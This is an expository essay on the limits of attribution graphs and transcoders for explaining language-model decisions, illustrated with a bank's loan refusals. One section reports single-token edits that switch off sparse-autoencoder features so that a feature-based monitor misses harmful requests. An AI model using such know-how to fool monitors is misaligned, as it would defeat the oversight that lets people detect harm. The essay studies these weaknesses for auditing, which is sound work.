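The traced task is completing an acronym, which most readers could do at a glance. A person can study a trace with 27 nodes in an afternoon, but more than 40% of the inputs to those nodes, weighted by importance, are unexplained. Keeping 236 nodes reduces the unexplained share to 13%.

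The diagrams that appear in papers are smaller still. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) reports a graph of 1,182 features for the Dallas prompt on Gemma-2-2B. The paper's automated method kept 458 features in eight groups, with a completeness of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A public, handmade diagram for the same prompt uses only 21 features in five groups. Its completeness is 0.70 and its replacement score is 0.30, so the version a non-specialist could follow accounts for less than a third of the influence from the prompt to the answer.

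Ameisen and colleagues choose not to measure how much their simplified diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out features that are necessary but uninteresting. In an addition problem, for example, many features only indicate that the prompt is about numbers. Leaving these out is sensible in a research paper about how the model adds. But when a bank reports to a regulator, the bank decides which features are uninteresting, and it may have reasons to prefer one explanation over another.

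Pruning features by influence can also remove one that decided the outcome. Suppose the model scores "refuse" at 5.1 and "approve" at 5.0, and a feature for foreign nationality adds 0.2 to "refuse". If the absolute values of all contributions to "refuse" add up to 20, the nationality feature accounts for 1% of the total. It could easily fall below the cutoff, although the model would have recommended approval without it. An analyst who suspects a particular factor should look for its features in the unpruned graph and test them directly.

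### Why the model attended to option B

Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph can show what information moved from one token to another, but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues found that this made their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts. One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865.

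Claude 3.5 Haiku answered B. According to the graph, it did so because features on the letter B in the question promoted B in the answer. This is correct but almost useless, because it doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. That depended on which option the attention heads selected, and the graph doesn't explain that selection.

The same gap affects most questions about long documents. For example, if clause 40 of a contract changes a definition in clause 3, the model has to use attention to connect the two. A graph might show that features on clause 3 influenced the answer without showing why the model attended to that clause.

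In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a partial repair. An attention head calculates a score for each pair of tokens by multiplying the activation at one token by a table of weights and then by the activation at the other. If both activations are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ × bⱼ × mᵢⱼ + terms for constants and errors

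Here aᵢ is the strength of feature i at the attending token, bⱼ is the strength of feature j at the token it might attend to, and mᵢⱼ depends on the head's weights and the directions of the two features. Suppose a feature for "a multiple-choice answer comes next" has strength 2 at the end of the prompt, a feature for "correct answer" has strength 3 on 1945, and mᵢⱼ is 0.5. The pair then adds 3 points to the score for attending to 1945.

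Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each arrow in the graph. An analyst can then start from an important arrow, find the heads that contribute most to it, and list the feature pairs that made those heads attend to the token.

For the World War II question, a fairly small group of heads carried the information about option B. These heads tended to attend to tokens with "correct answer" features in any context, and more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers weakened these features on option B, and in further tests also strengthened them on A or C. They report that the resulting changes in the model's answer confirmed the mechanism.

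The method also showed that when a user asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow, some attention heads attended to "banana" if the colour matched and others did so if it did not. The two groups pushed the model towards "yes" and "no" respectively. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads was enough to change the answer from "yes" to "no". The researchers had expected Haiku to retrieve the colour of bananas and then compare it with "yellow", but they found no clear evidence of this.

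The same heads seemed to check whether 18 + 5 = 23, again without clear signs that the model had first calculated the sum. Similarly, a bank's model that confirms an applicant's stated income matches her payslips may have recognised the match without calculating her income. In that case, a report saying that the model calculated her income would be wrong.

The repair has costs:

- The number of possible routes through successive attention heads grows exponentially with the distance between two features. To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer in place of transcoders. Influence through the MLP layers is then no longer linear, so those arrows may be hard to interpret or apply only to the prompt in question.
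- A head compares the scores of all tokens before it divides its attention among them. A token can therefore receive attention because the others scored low. The method produces the numbers needed to see this, but someone has to find the important cases by hand.
- The number of pairs grows quickly. With 100 active features at each of two tokens, a single head has 10,000 pairs.

Error nodes also remain a problem. Kamath and colleagues looked at what had activated the "correct answer" features for 1945. They found that features for the end of World War II contributed, but error nodes hid the details of what had come from other tokens. So they could explain how the model found the option it had marked as correct, but only partly how it had come to mark that option.

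*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further so that its attention heads attend to fewer tokens. In GPT-2 retrained this way, covering 90% of the influence on an arrow took, on average, 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the ordinary model. The resulting graphs are much simpler, but they describe the retrained model, so they could explain a bank's decisions only if the bank used that model to make them.

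### Features that are off

An attribution graph normally contains only features that were active. This keeps it manageable, since only a few hundred of the tens of millions of features are active on a token. But the reason for an answer can be that some feature was inactive.

Lindsey and colleagues studied why Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes invents facts. The model has "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks a question. Features for well-known people and for questions with known answers suppress them. When the user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the "can't answer" features are off and the model says "basketball". When the user asks about Michael Batkin, an invented name, they stay active.

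Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives 3 points from features that mark the start of a reply and −5 from the Michael Jordan features. Its score is −2, so its strength is zero and it does not appear in the graph. The graph can still show why the model chose basketball over football, but not why it gave an answer at all.

This matters most when the model is wrong. In one case, the model gave a wrong answer when prompted to name a paper by a researcher whose name was familiar to it but whose papers apparently were not. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that the familiar name had suppressed the "can't answer" features. A standard graph would show which features promoted the title, but not the inactive "can't answer" features that would normally have prevented the guess. A bank's model could make a similar mistake if a well-known employer's name suppressed its usual request for more documents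 when a file is incomplete.

An analyst can add an inactive feature to the graph, but first has to know which of the millions to suspect. Ameisen and colleagues compared pairs of prompts, such as one with a known name and one with an unknown name, and looked at features that were active in at least one of them. For a loan decision, the analyst could compare the applicant's file with a copy that has one fact changed, but this works only for facts the analyst thinks of changing. The researchers also mention, only as a possibility, searching for features that would become active if a single other feature were switched off.

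So absorption is not the only reason a missing nationality feature proves little. Pruning might have removed the feature from the graph, or the information could be in an error node or have affected only the attention patterns. Lindsey and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about safety audits. They think their method could reveal some problems but would quite likely miss an important one, so finding nothing should make an auditor only slightly more confident that a model is safe.

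### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the rate is difficult to quantify. They don't report how many prompts they tried or what they counted as satisfying, and the people who judged the results had developed the method. They also chose the prompts, and a different selection could have produced a much higher or lower figure. The estimate is useful mainly as an admission that the method usually fell short, even for experts with full access to the model.

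In one case study, the model sometimes chose a rhyming word before it began the line of a poem. The researchers found features for the planned word in about half of the poems they examined. They couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned ahead in the other half or the dictionary lacked the necessary features.

Later studies report success rates for narrower tasks. The highest is 97 out of 100, in Patel and colleagues' test, but the researchers knew in advance which state or country to look for. For an open-ended search, they made graphs for 1,000 short Wikipedia passages and had a language model pick the ten most promising. They read those ten and found two interesting. In one, features for rivers were active before the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the prompt didn't mention water. Nobody read the other 990 graphs, so the method's success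 rate across all 1,000 passages is unknown.

Birardi and Paulo measured how often changing the features in a graph could redirect an answer, for example from one state's capital to another's. Their results for four kinds of two-step question on Gemma-2-2B varied widely:

| Question | Pairs tested | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% |
| Author of the book in which a character appears | 90 | 77.8% |
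| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% |

These rates are generous because, for each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried up to seven combinations of feature groups, searched for a strength that worked, and counted a success if any attempt produced the new answer. Random features did worse on every kind of question with a similar search, so the groups clearly contained relevant information. But the researchers developed their method on the state capitals, and they could not tell whether the failures on other kinds of question came from the grouping, the graphs or the dictionary. They think the missing account of attention plausibly explains some of these failures.

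In all four tests, the researchers knew the correct intermediate step before they looked at the graph. An analyst explaining a loan refusal doesn't know which steps the model took, and six months of account statements are far longer than any of these prompts.

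## Checking that the traced steps are the model's own

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, but the bank's decisions come from the original. A graph for a loan refusal might show "missed payments" leading to "high risk" and then to "refuse". The original model may have reached the same refusal by another route, because the error nodes only guarantee that the two models' outputs match. Interventions on the original model can help check whether it followed the steps in the graph.

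### How a copy can match the output with a different method

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows the problem in a tiny example, which he describes as very preliminary. The system turns every number in a list into its absolute value, so −0.3 becomes 0.3, and handles each number separately. When Olah trained transcoders to imitate it on random lists, they learned the same method.

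He then repeated one list (three ones followed by zeros) in the training data. When this list made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a feature that recognises it and outputs the whole list at once. The original system treats the list like any other. The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut because recognising the list uses one active feature, while handling the three ones separately uses three.

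To see the difference, let the memorising feature have the strength x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2, or zero if that is negative, and let it write this strength into each of the first three outputs:

| First three inputs | Original system | Memorising feature |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.5, 1, 1) | (0.5, 1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |

The original and the copy give the same outputs on the repeated list. Changing one input shows that they use different methods, because one output changes in the original and three change in the copy. Other features in a full transcoder might correct some of this error.

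A transcoder can diverge only so far from the model's own steps, because it has to match the model's activations after every layer. Olah compares this to sorting programs, which can use many methods but would probably have to use the same one if their memory had to match after every step. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) offers some support, using a model whose true features are known. The directions in which transcoder features write their output had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true ones, compared with 0.47 for an SAE. The transcoder's score is still well short of 1, which would be an exact match.

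Matching outputs don't prove that a replacement model follows the same steps as the original. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement model for a small language model chose the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time. The paper found no circuits of a certain kind in the small model, where a circuit is a set of connected parts that together produce a behaviour. It concludes from the high agreement that a poor breakdown into features can't explain this result. Such agreement makes a gross failure of the breakdown unlikely, but the features could still have bypassed the missing circuits.

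### What Anthropic's interventions tested

Ameisen and colleagues use "mechanistic faithfulness" to mean how similarly the replacement model and the original respond to changes inside them. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in the graph in turn and measured how much later features changed. They compared these effects with the influence the graph assigned to each pair of features and found a Spearman correlation of 0.72, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated.

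The graph is therefore a fairly good guide to which effects are large. But the comparison used absolute values, so it did not test whether the graph correctly shows if one feature strengthens or weakens another.

Some of the agreement was also hard to avoid. A direct arrow from feature A to feature B comes from fixed weights, and the researchers also kept the attention patterns fixed during the interventions. Suppressing A then weakens B almost automatically, so they describe direct arrows as "nearly forced" to be confirmed. The later effects are the real test. We learn little if suppressing "missed payments" weakens "high risk", but more if it also makes the refusal less likely.

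In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the 18-layer model and its replacement model, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. For example, if the real effect was (1, 0), a predicted effect of (0.8, 0.6) would have these scores.

The errors compounded over later layers. The predicted direction gradually became less accurate, and the predicted size could become badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. The researchers suspect the size errors arise because the replacement model doesn't recalculate the normalization divisors after a change. This test gives the least support for links between features many layers apart, which complex queries probably depend on.

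The interventions in the case studies mostly worked, but they were much coarser tests. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed groups of features and checked only whether the effects went in the expected direction. They also tried the intervention at several layers and used the layer that gave the largest effect.

Features are worth testing in groups, because an analyst who tests them one at a time could wrongly dismiss a whole group that matters. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found that switching off a single CLT feature usually had no effect, because other features had similar functions. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and about 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had any effect when switched off alone.

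Choosing the most effective layer is harder to defend in a test, because the analyst gets several chances to confirm the hypothesis. An authority should ask for the results at every layer tried, and could also ask the analyst to predict them. For example, in a graph for completing an acronym, features for the word "Analytics" acted mainly through features in layer 13 and beyond, so suppressing the "Analytics" features should have less effect if the intervention also holds those later layers fixed.

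An explanation can be broadly right but wrong in its details, as in one test of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91. Both results support a separate pathway for the last digit, but they don't establish how that pathway works. The first answer fits the idea that the model added the remaining digit to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. The second doesn't, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, not 1.

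### A two-step calculation rebuilt in one

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests CLTs on a model whose steps are known because the researchers set its weights by hand. The model calculates (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true when exactly one of its inputs is true. Each input is 1 if true and −1 if false.

The first layer calculates four intermediate values:

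e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

ReLU replaces a negative number with zero. If a is true and b is false, e is 1 − (−1) − 1 = 1. The second layer combines the intermediate values into the answer:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If both XORs are true, two of the four values are 1 and the answer is 2 − 1 = 1. Otherwise, the answer is 0.

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With enough features and a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and produced both the intermediate values and the answer. The other four activated when one of the XORs was false.

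A set of per-layer transcoders also rebuilt the outputs perfectly, but its second layer calculated the answer from e, f, g and h, as the original does. We can tell the two copies apart by changing an intermediate value. Let a and d be true and b and c false, so that e and h are 1, and then set e to 0 before the second layer:

| Model | Answer normally | Answer with e set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 |
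| Per-layer transcoders | 1 | 0 |
| CLT | 1 | 1 |

The CLT's answer stays at 1 because a first-layer feature has already written it. A graph based on this CLT would show the inputs leading directly to the answer and have no error nodes. It would get perfect completeness and replacement scores while omitting a step the original model depends on.

Switching off a CLT feature might not expose this mistake. The feature writes both the intermediate values and the answer, so we would expect removing it to change the answer whichever route the original model uses. The study therefore recommends breaking the connection between the layers, which should destroy the behaviour if it depends on a later layer using what an earlier one calculated.

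### Why one step costs less than two

The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut. In the CLTs that Ameisen and colleagues trained, a feature's penalty depends on its strength and the combined length of its decoder vectors, the directions it writes to each layer. Adding a decoder vector increases the combined length by less than that vector's own length.

Suppose a feature needs a decoder vector of length 1 to write to one layer. Two separate features with a strength of 1, each writing to a different layer, have a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, before a further function flattens large values. One feature of the same strength that writes to both layers has a penalty of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. For ten layers, the penalty is 10 with separate features and about 3.16 with a single feature. In a TopK CLT, which only limits the number of active features, the extra decoder vectors add no penalty.

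The CLT's lookup table used eight features, compared with five neurons in the original circuit, and the gap widens quickly in larger problems. If the expression had 20 XORs instead of two, the original method would need 41 neurons, while the lookup table would need over a million features (2²⁰) for the true cases alone. The researchers accept that lookup tables may be infeasible in realistic problems, which could force a CLT to learn the intermediate steps.

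But the penalty applies to features active at the same time, not to the size of the dictionary, so a CLT with millions of features has room for shortcuts covering many common combinations. Shortcuts therefore seem more likely for familiar questions than for an unusual combination of facts in a loan application.

### Signs of collapsed steps in language models

The researchers call their evidence from language models preliminary because nobody knows the models' true circuits. They trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2, keeping the training otherwise the same. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. We would expect this pattern if early CLT features were doing computation that the model itself does in later layers.

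For Gemma-2-2B, the researchers added up how much each layer's features contributed to the most likely next token. In the CLT's graphs, nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers, while in the graphs from per-layer transcoders it was spread fairly evenly across layers. The experiment used 60 prompts according to the text but 45 according to the figure caption. The CLT and the per-layer transcoders both came from earlier work, so differences in training could explain some of the contrast.

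Neither result proves that steps are missing, because a feature that persists from the first layer to the tenth looks the same in a CLT as a shortcut that skips the layers in between.

The most concrete case is a passage from the MIT licence, a standard software licence, in which Gemma-2-2B correctly predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In the graph from per-layer transcoders, features for forms of the word "sell" combined with features for lists of present-tense verbs. This suggests that the model used general grammar as well as its memory of the licence. In the CLT graph, the features for "sell" connected mainly to features in the first two layers, most of which identified particular tokens or were active on any text. This suggests that the model relied on memory alone.

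The researchers found no counterpart to the present-tense features in the CLT, so they tested whether these features had a general role. The features were active at the expected place in 11 of 20 new texts containing lists of such verbs and in none of 20 control texts. When the researchers reversed the features' effect with moderate strength, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell", and its prediction changed similarly on a licence they had invented.

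This is good evidence that the CLT missed something the model can use. It doesn't show how much the model relied on grammar when completing the real licence. The researchers also accept that the CLT could be right and the intermediate step could be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders.

Readers of the study raised several objections:

- One reader thought the licence case might only show that the CLT had missed one feature. The researchers replied that the training objective encourages CLTs to miss such features, and that they were working on more cases.
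- The same reader argued that a one-layer CLT could be faithful, since a single MLP layer can do the whole Boolean calculation. The researchers answered that the real circuit has two steps, and that a CLT is supposed to show how the original solved the task.
- Another reader wanted to see inputs on which the CLT and the original give different answers, because an unfaithful explanation matters only if it leads to wrong predictions in new situations. The researchers liked the proposed test, but pointed out that two methods of multiplication can agree on every pair of numbers and still be different methods.

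The last disagreement matters for regulation. A supervisor who mainly wants to predict the model's behaviour could accept the reader's standard, but an applicant entitled to an account of the procedure "actually applied" has a better case for the stricter one.

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, compares a CLT with a mechanism that other researchers had found in GPT-2. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. The earlier work found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress years before it. Goodfire found CLT features that also promoted larger numbers, but the most influential one depended little on the starting year. It could promote 62 even when the starting year was 1790.

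Another feature was active only for starting years from 1706 to 1714. Many narrow features like this could together make the general comparison. Goodfire also selected its features using a single prompt and measured each one's effect on the output separately. But an analyst reading this graph might still report a collection of special cases, even though the neurons appear to make a general comparison.

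### What a shorter path hides

The CLT's paths average 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7. This is one of its main advantages, because shorter paths have fewer steps to interpret and fewer places where a missing feature can interrupt the path.

Many of the removed steps are probably repetition. Models often strengthen the same information across successive layers, which keeps newer information from obscuring it. When Ameisen and colleagues traced "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with per-layer transcoders, one path had seven steps of Copenhagen features. The CLT reduced them to features in the first layer.

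But in the same example, the shorter CLT graph omits an interaction that appears in the per-layer graph, where Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature and the two kinds of feature then strengthened each other. If the original model works that way, the CLT graph is wrong about how the model reached "Denmark".

The saving is therefore suspect when we want to know whether the model reasoned in steps. Suppose a bank's model first infers from an applicant's statements that her income is irregular and then refuses her because of it. A CLT might connect the statements directly to the refusal. The explanation she receives would then leave out the inference, which she could have disputed by showing that her contract guarantees a monthly minimum.

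Because CLTs tend to remove steps, finding an intermediate step is stronger evidence than finding none. The Texas features appeared in the Dallas graph despite this tendency, and swapping them for California features changed the answer. The direct route from Dallas to Austin is less certain, since the CLT could have created part of it.

Per-layer transcoders can also learn a method of their own, as Olah's example shows, so simply trusting them instead isn't enough. In the 18-layer model, per-layer and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) also predicted the direction of changes about equally well. Per-layer transcoders better predicted the size of the changes one layer later, but their errors then grew slightly faster in the largest dictionaries. The study of unfaithful CLTs suggests comparing the graphs from the two types. If one graph contains an intermediate step that the other lacks, the analyst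 can test that step in the original model.

### When several circuits fit the same behaviour

Interventions can also support more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to calculate XOR. It was small enough for them to check every candidate circuit. Many parts of the network could each produce all the right answers alone, and each part had several consistent interpretations.

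They also started from candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate values. To test a match, they replaced an intermediate value with the one from another input and checked whether the network's output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms, and each passed perfectly in several places in the network.

Two algorithms for XOR can compute different intermediate values. One could compute "a or b" and "both a and b", then check that the former is true and the latter is false. Another could compute "a without b" and "b without a", then check whether either is true. If a and b are both true, both intermediate values are true in the first algorithm and false in the second, although the final answer is the same.

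Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they contain the same algorithm in different parts of the network. An applicant would not care about that difference, but she would care if the explanations differed on whether the model had calculated her debts or compared her with earlier applicants. It is also unclear how often such conflicts occur in large language models, where nobody can check every possible circuit. But the result shows that a perfect score on an intervention test doesn't rule out other explanations.

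The paper considers whether an explanation needs to be unique. One could accept any explanation that lets people predict or control the model's behaviour, or require an explanation to meet several different criteria. A bank with two explanations that pass the same tests could choose the more convenient one, so its report should state which competing explanations the analyst tested and which passed.

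A circuit's small size does not show that its steps are the model's own, either. The post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* examines language models trained with most of their weights at zero to make their circuits simpler. It gives four lines of evidence that the method for extracting these circuits produces unfaithful ones, and warns against judging explanations only by size and task performance.

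### Training replacement models to be more faithful

Olah proposes adding a penalty based on the Jacobian, a table showing how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Near the repeated list of three ones, each output of the original system depends only on its own input. With the memorising feature, each output depends on all three inputs:

| | Effect of x₁ | Effect of x₂ | Effect of x₃ |
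|---|---|---|---|
| First output, original | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First output, memorising feature | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When Olah penalized the difference between the two tables, the memorising feature disappeared, though some other features remained slightly distorted. He notes that a transcoder could satisfy the penalty with features that have large weights but are barely active. He also notes that an exact match may be undesirable, because superposition mixes the effects of unrelated features into the original model's table.

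*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* applies a similar measure to six public transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models. In late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1–0.2 below a simpler method that keeps a small number of the model's own neurons. Almost all of the transcoders' score came from features that closely resembled single neurons.

For CLTs, the most promising change according to the study of collapsed steps is to penalize each decoder vector separately, so that writing to two layers carries the same penalty as using two features. One reader had already tried this on the open model Qwen 3 and saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers. The experiment was small and informal, but it suggests that the penalty's formula may not be the main cause of the imbalance.

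Another approach is to train directly for a good attribution graph. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) tried optimising the replacement score, but the results were unstable and noisy. Even if this had worked, the graph could still have been missing a step, since the Boolean example shows that a perfect score doesn't rule that out.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It uses sparse features to describe how training for reasoning changed the MLP layers of a 7-billion-parameter model. The base model's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's on 39% of tokens. Giving the base model the reasoning model's weights outside the MLP layers reduced this to 28.5%, and adding the sparse features reduced it to 9–14%.

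The researchers also tested mixtures in which the sparse version replaced only some of the reasoning model's layers. When they trained the sparse version without an extra term called the bridging loss, its activations still stayed close to the reasoning model's, but the mixtures' predictions were substantially worse. Small errors in the activations therefore did not guarantee that the sparse layers could work with the original ones. An authority's expert could test a bank's replacement model the same way, by swapping in a few layers at a time.

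## Testing whether the explanation survives rewording and manipulation

Interventions can show that the "missed payments" feature led the bank's model to refuse a loan application as it was worded. A different clerk might have recorded the same fact as "the borrower did not pay in March" instead of "the March instalment is overdue". If the rewording changes the features behind the refusal but not the decision, the explanation given to the applicant depends partly on the clerk's wording.

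Ordinary rewording includes synonyms, paraphrases and new layouts that nobody chose for their effect on the features. Deliberate manipulation means choosing words because they make the features misleading. For example, a bank that wanted to hide the influence of nationality could search for a harmless-looking word that keeps the nationality feature off when included in its standard instructions. An explanation can survive ordinary rewording and still be easy to manipulate, so it needs a separate test for each.

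### Changing a single token

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of change on three open models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B). Their four datasets contained harmful and harmless requests, business and sports headlines, positive and negative reviews, and texts about the arts and the sciences.

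They measured change with an overlap ratio, the share of the most active features that two texts have in common:

overlap ratio = (features among the k most active on both texts) / k

If k is 50 and the ratio falls to 70%, 35 features remain on the list. At 25%, 12 or 13 remain.

In the manipulation tests, the researchers replaced one token in a text or added one at the end. They paired each text with an unrelated one, using only pairs whose features overlapped by less than 30% (35% for the smallest model). When they tried to change as many features as possible, the text's overlap with its original fell to about 20–30%, roughly as low as its overlap with an unrelated text. When they tried to match the unrelated text's features instead, replacing or adding one token nearly doubled the overlap with that text.

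These results are for Gemma-2-9B on harmful requests, and the other models and datasets showed similar trends. They are averages over every position where the researchers tried a change, so someone who could pick the best position would do better.

Li and colleagues also tried to switch chosen features on or off. They succeeded with over 60% of the features, and with about 90% when switching them off. They consistently failed to switch on the features that were least active on a text, probably because many of these never activate on anything. But they could switch off features with clear, well-established labels, so an auditor has one more reason not to trust an inactive nationality feature.

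The features changed much more than the model's own activations seem to have. The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that use a weighted sum of the activations to detect a concept. Each probe was trained on one broad concept, such as whether a request was harmful, and was at least 90% accurate on the original texts. On the altered texts, the probes' miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. A monitor that relied on features could therefore miss a harmful request even though the harm was still detectable from the model's activations.

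The probes can't show that the meaning stayed the same in every respect. Replacing "paid" with "unpaid" changes a fact that matters to a lender, but a probe for business news would give the same output. Li and colleagues assume that small edits change the meaning only slightly, so some of the changed features may reflect real changes in meaning.

### What a synonym changes

In another test, a language model wrote 50 versions of a text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. The most active features overlapped with those of the original by 66–73% on average, depending on the model and dictionary, so even this minor change replaced about 30% of them. But it didn't switch any of the selected features on or off.

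These results are compatible because the test of switching features off used those most active on the original text. These features stayed on, so the changes must have been further down the list. Some of the features that left the list may also have stayed active at a lower rank, because k was the number of features active on the unrelated text. We learn less from the result for switching features on, because deliberate manipulation couldn't activate those features either.

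An explanation that relies on a few very active features should therefore hold up much better when a word is replaced with a synonym than one that relies on many weak features. But the tests used mid-sized models and texts of only 5–30 tokens, and the researchers read the features at the last token after adding the phrase "The previous sentence is about". In six months of account statements, one word is a much smaller part of the text, but there are also far more words to change. Li and colleagues expect transcoders to have the same weakness, though they didn't test any.

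*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal, 2026) finds that a model resists harmful prompts better with an SAE inserted into it. This result does not show whether an explanation is stable.

### Why rare features disappear

Paraphrasing a whole text is a harder test than replacing one word. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a TopK SAE feature that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase.

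The main GPT-2 dictionary keeps up to 128 features active. Common features, those active on at least half of all activations, stayed active about 96% of the time. Rare features, those active on 0.5–5% of activations, stayed active 58.5% of the time on one set of texts and 46.7% on a larger set of 856.

The cutoff explains much of why features drop out after a paraphrase. In one case, a rare feature ranked last among the 128 active features, with a score only 0.022 above the cutoff. After a paraphrase that kept the sentence's content, it fell to 155th and became inactive. Features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it.

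Allowing more active features makes this worse. Huang and colleagues trained dictionaries of three sizes with three limits on the number of active features. Averaged over the sizes, the results were:

| Active features allowed | Rare features still active after a paraphrase | Texts with almost a tie at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% | 10% |
| 64 | 59.1% | 27% |
| 128 | 49.7% | 54% |

Dictionary size made little difference. Reconstruction improved as the limit rose, so a developer who chooses the most accurate dictionary may also get less stable rare features.

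The researchers added a training term that keeps the features active on a text ranked above their closest competitors on its paraphrase. On the larger set, this raised the share of rare features that stayed active from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no loss of accuracy. On Gemma-2-9B, the share fell slightly, from 64.7% to 63.9%. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, the share was already high and rose from 92.9% to 94.6%. Because the results differ so much between models, an authority needs the figure for the specific dictionary used for the explanation.

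A feature for a particular phrase should switch off when the phrase is gone, so some disappearances are not faults. The measurements also used the average activation over all the tokens of a text, while an attribution graph uses features at individual tokens. Huang and colleagues left features below the 0.5% limit out of these averages because they had too little data on them, and a feature for an unusual contract clause would probably fall below that limit.

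*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) gives a more favourable result for large sets of texts. It selected features for personality traits by comparing 500 pairs of texts per trait, and the features still met the selection criteria after a language model paraphrased every pair. But the feature for openness was active on only 208 of the paraphrased texts that showed the trait, and on 113 of those that didn't. The feature can help compare two large sets of applications, but it would be a poor basis for explaining a single application.

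### Whether circuits and graphs stay the same

An explanation of a multi-step answer also depends on how its parts connect. Most research on the stability of these connections concerns circuits made of the model's own components, such as attention heads, rather than SAE features.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied simple tasks such as choosing a singular or plural verb after "The book on the table". They took 1,000 prompts in several sentence patterns and found the circuit for each prompt. In GPT-2 small, the patterns formed two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. In one case, they tried to use a circuit from one prompt to make plural verbs more likely on another, but singular verbs became more likely instead.

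They conclude that the model really uses different circuits for different patterns. If they are right, the correct explanation can change when a query is reworded. So an analyst who finds a different graph for a reworded loan file can't assume that either graph is wrong, and has to repeat the interventions on both versions. However, the patterns may differ from one another more than careful paraphrases of a single sentence would.

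The circuits researchers find can change even when the wording doesn't. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated the search for circuits on 100 resampled versions of each dataset. They found that resampling, paraphrasing and changing the method's settings could all produce very different circuits. This is partly because a component's effect varies widely between prompts, which makes averages over prompts unreliable. A bank's claim about how its model usually decides relies on such an average, though a graph of a single decision doesn't. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely resample their data and report how stable their results are.

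Other studies found that part of the circuit survives:

- *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the instructions for rating texts, on two models with 7 and 12 billion parameters. At least 45% of the components stayed the same in every comparison, while the connections between them shifted.
- *Query Circuits* (2025) compared circuits for differently worded versions of one query, each limited to 500 connections. All of them shared 66.
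- *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that attribution graphs share a stable core of features across prompts.

The 45% is a Jaccard index, the number of shared items divided by the number that appear in either set. Two circuits with 100 components each that share 62 have a Jaccard index of 62/138, or 45%. For the same circuits, the overlap ratio that Li and colleagues use would be 62%, so figures from different studies need converting to the same measure before comparison.

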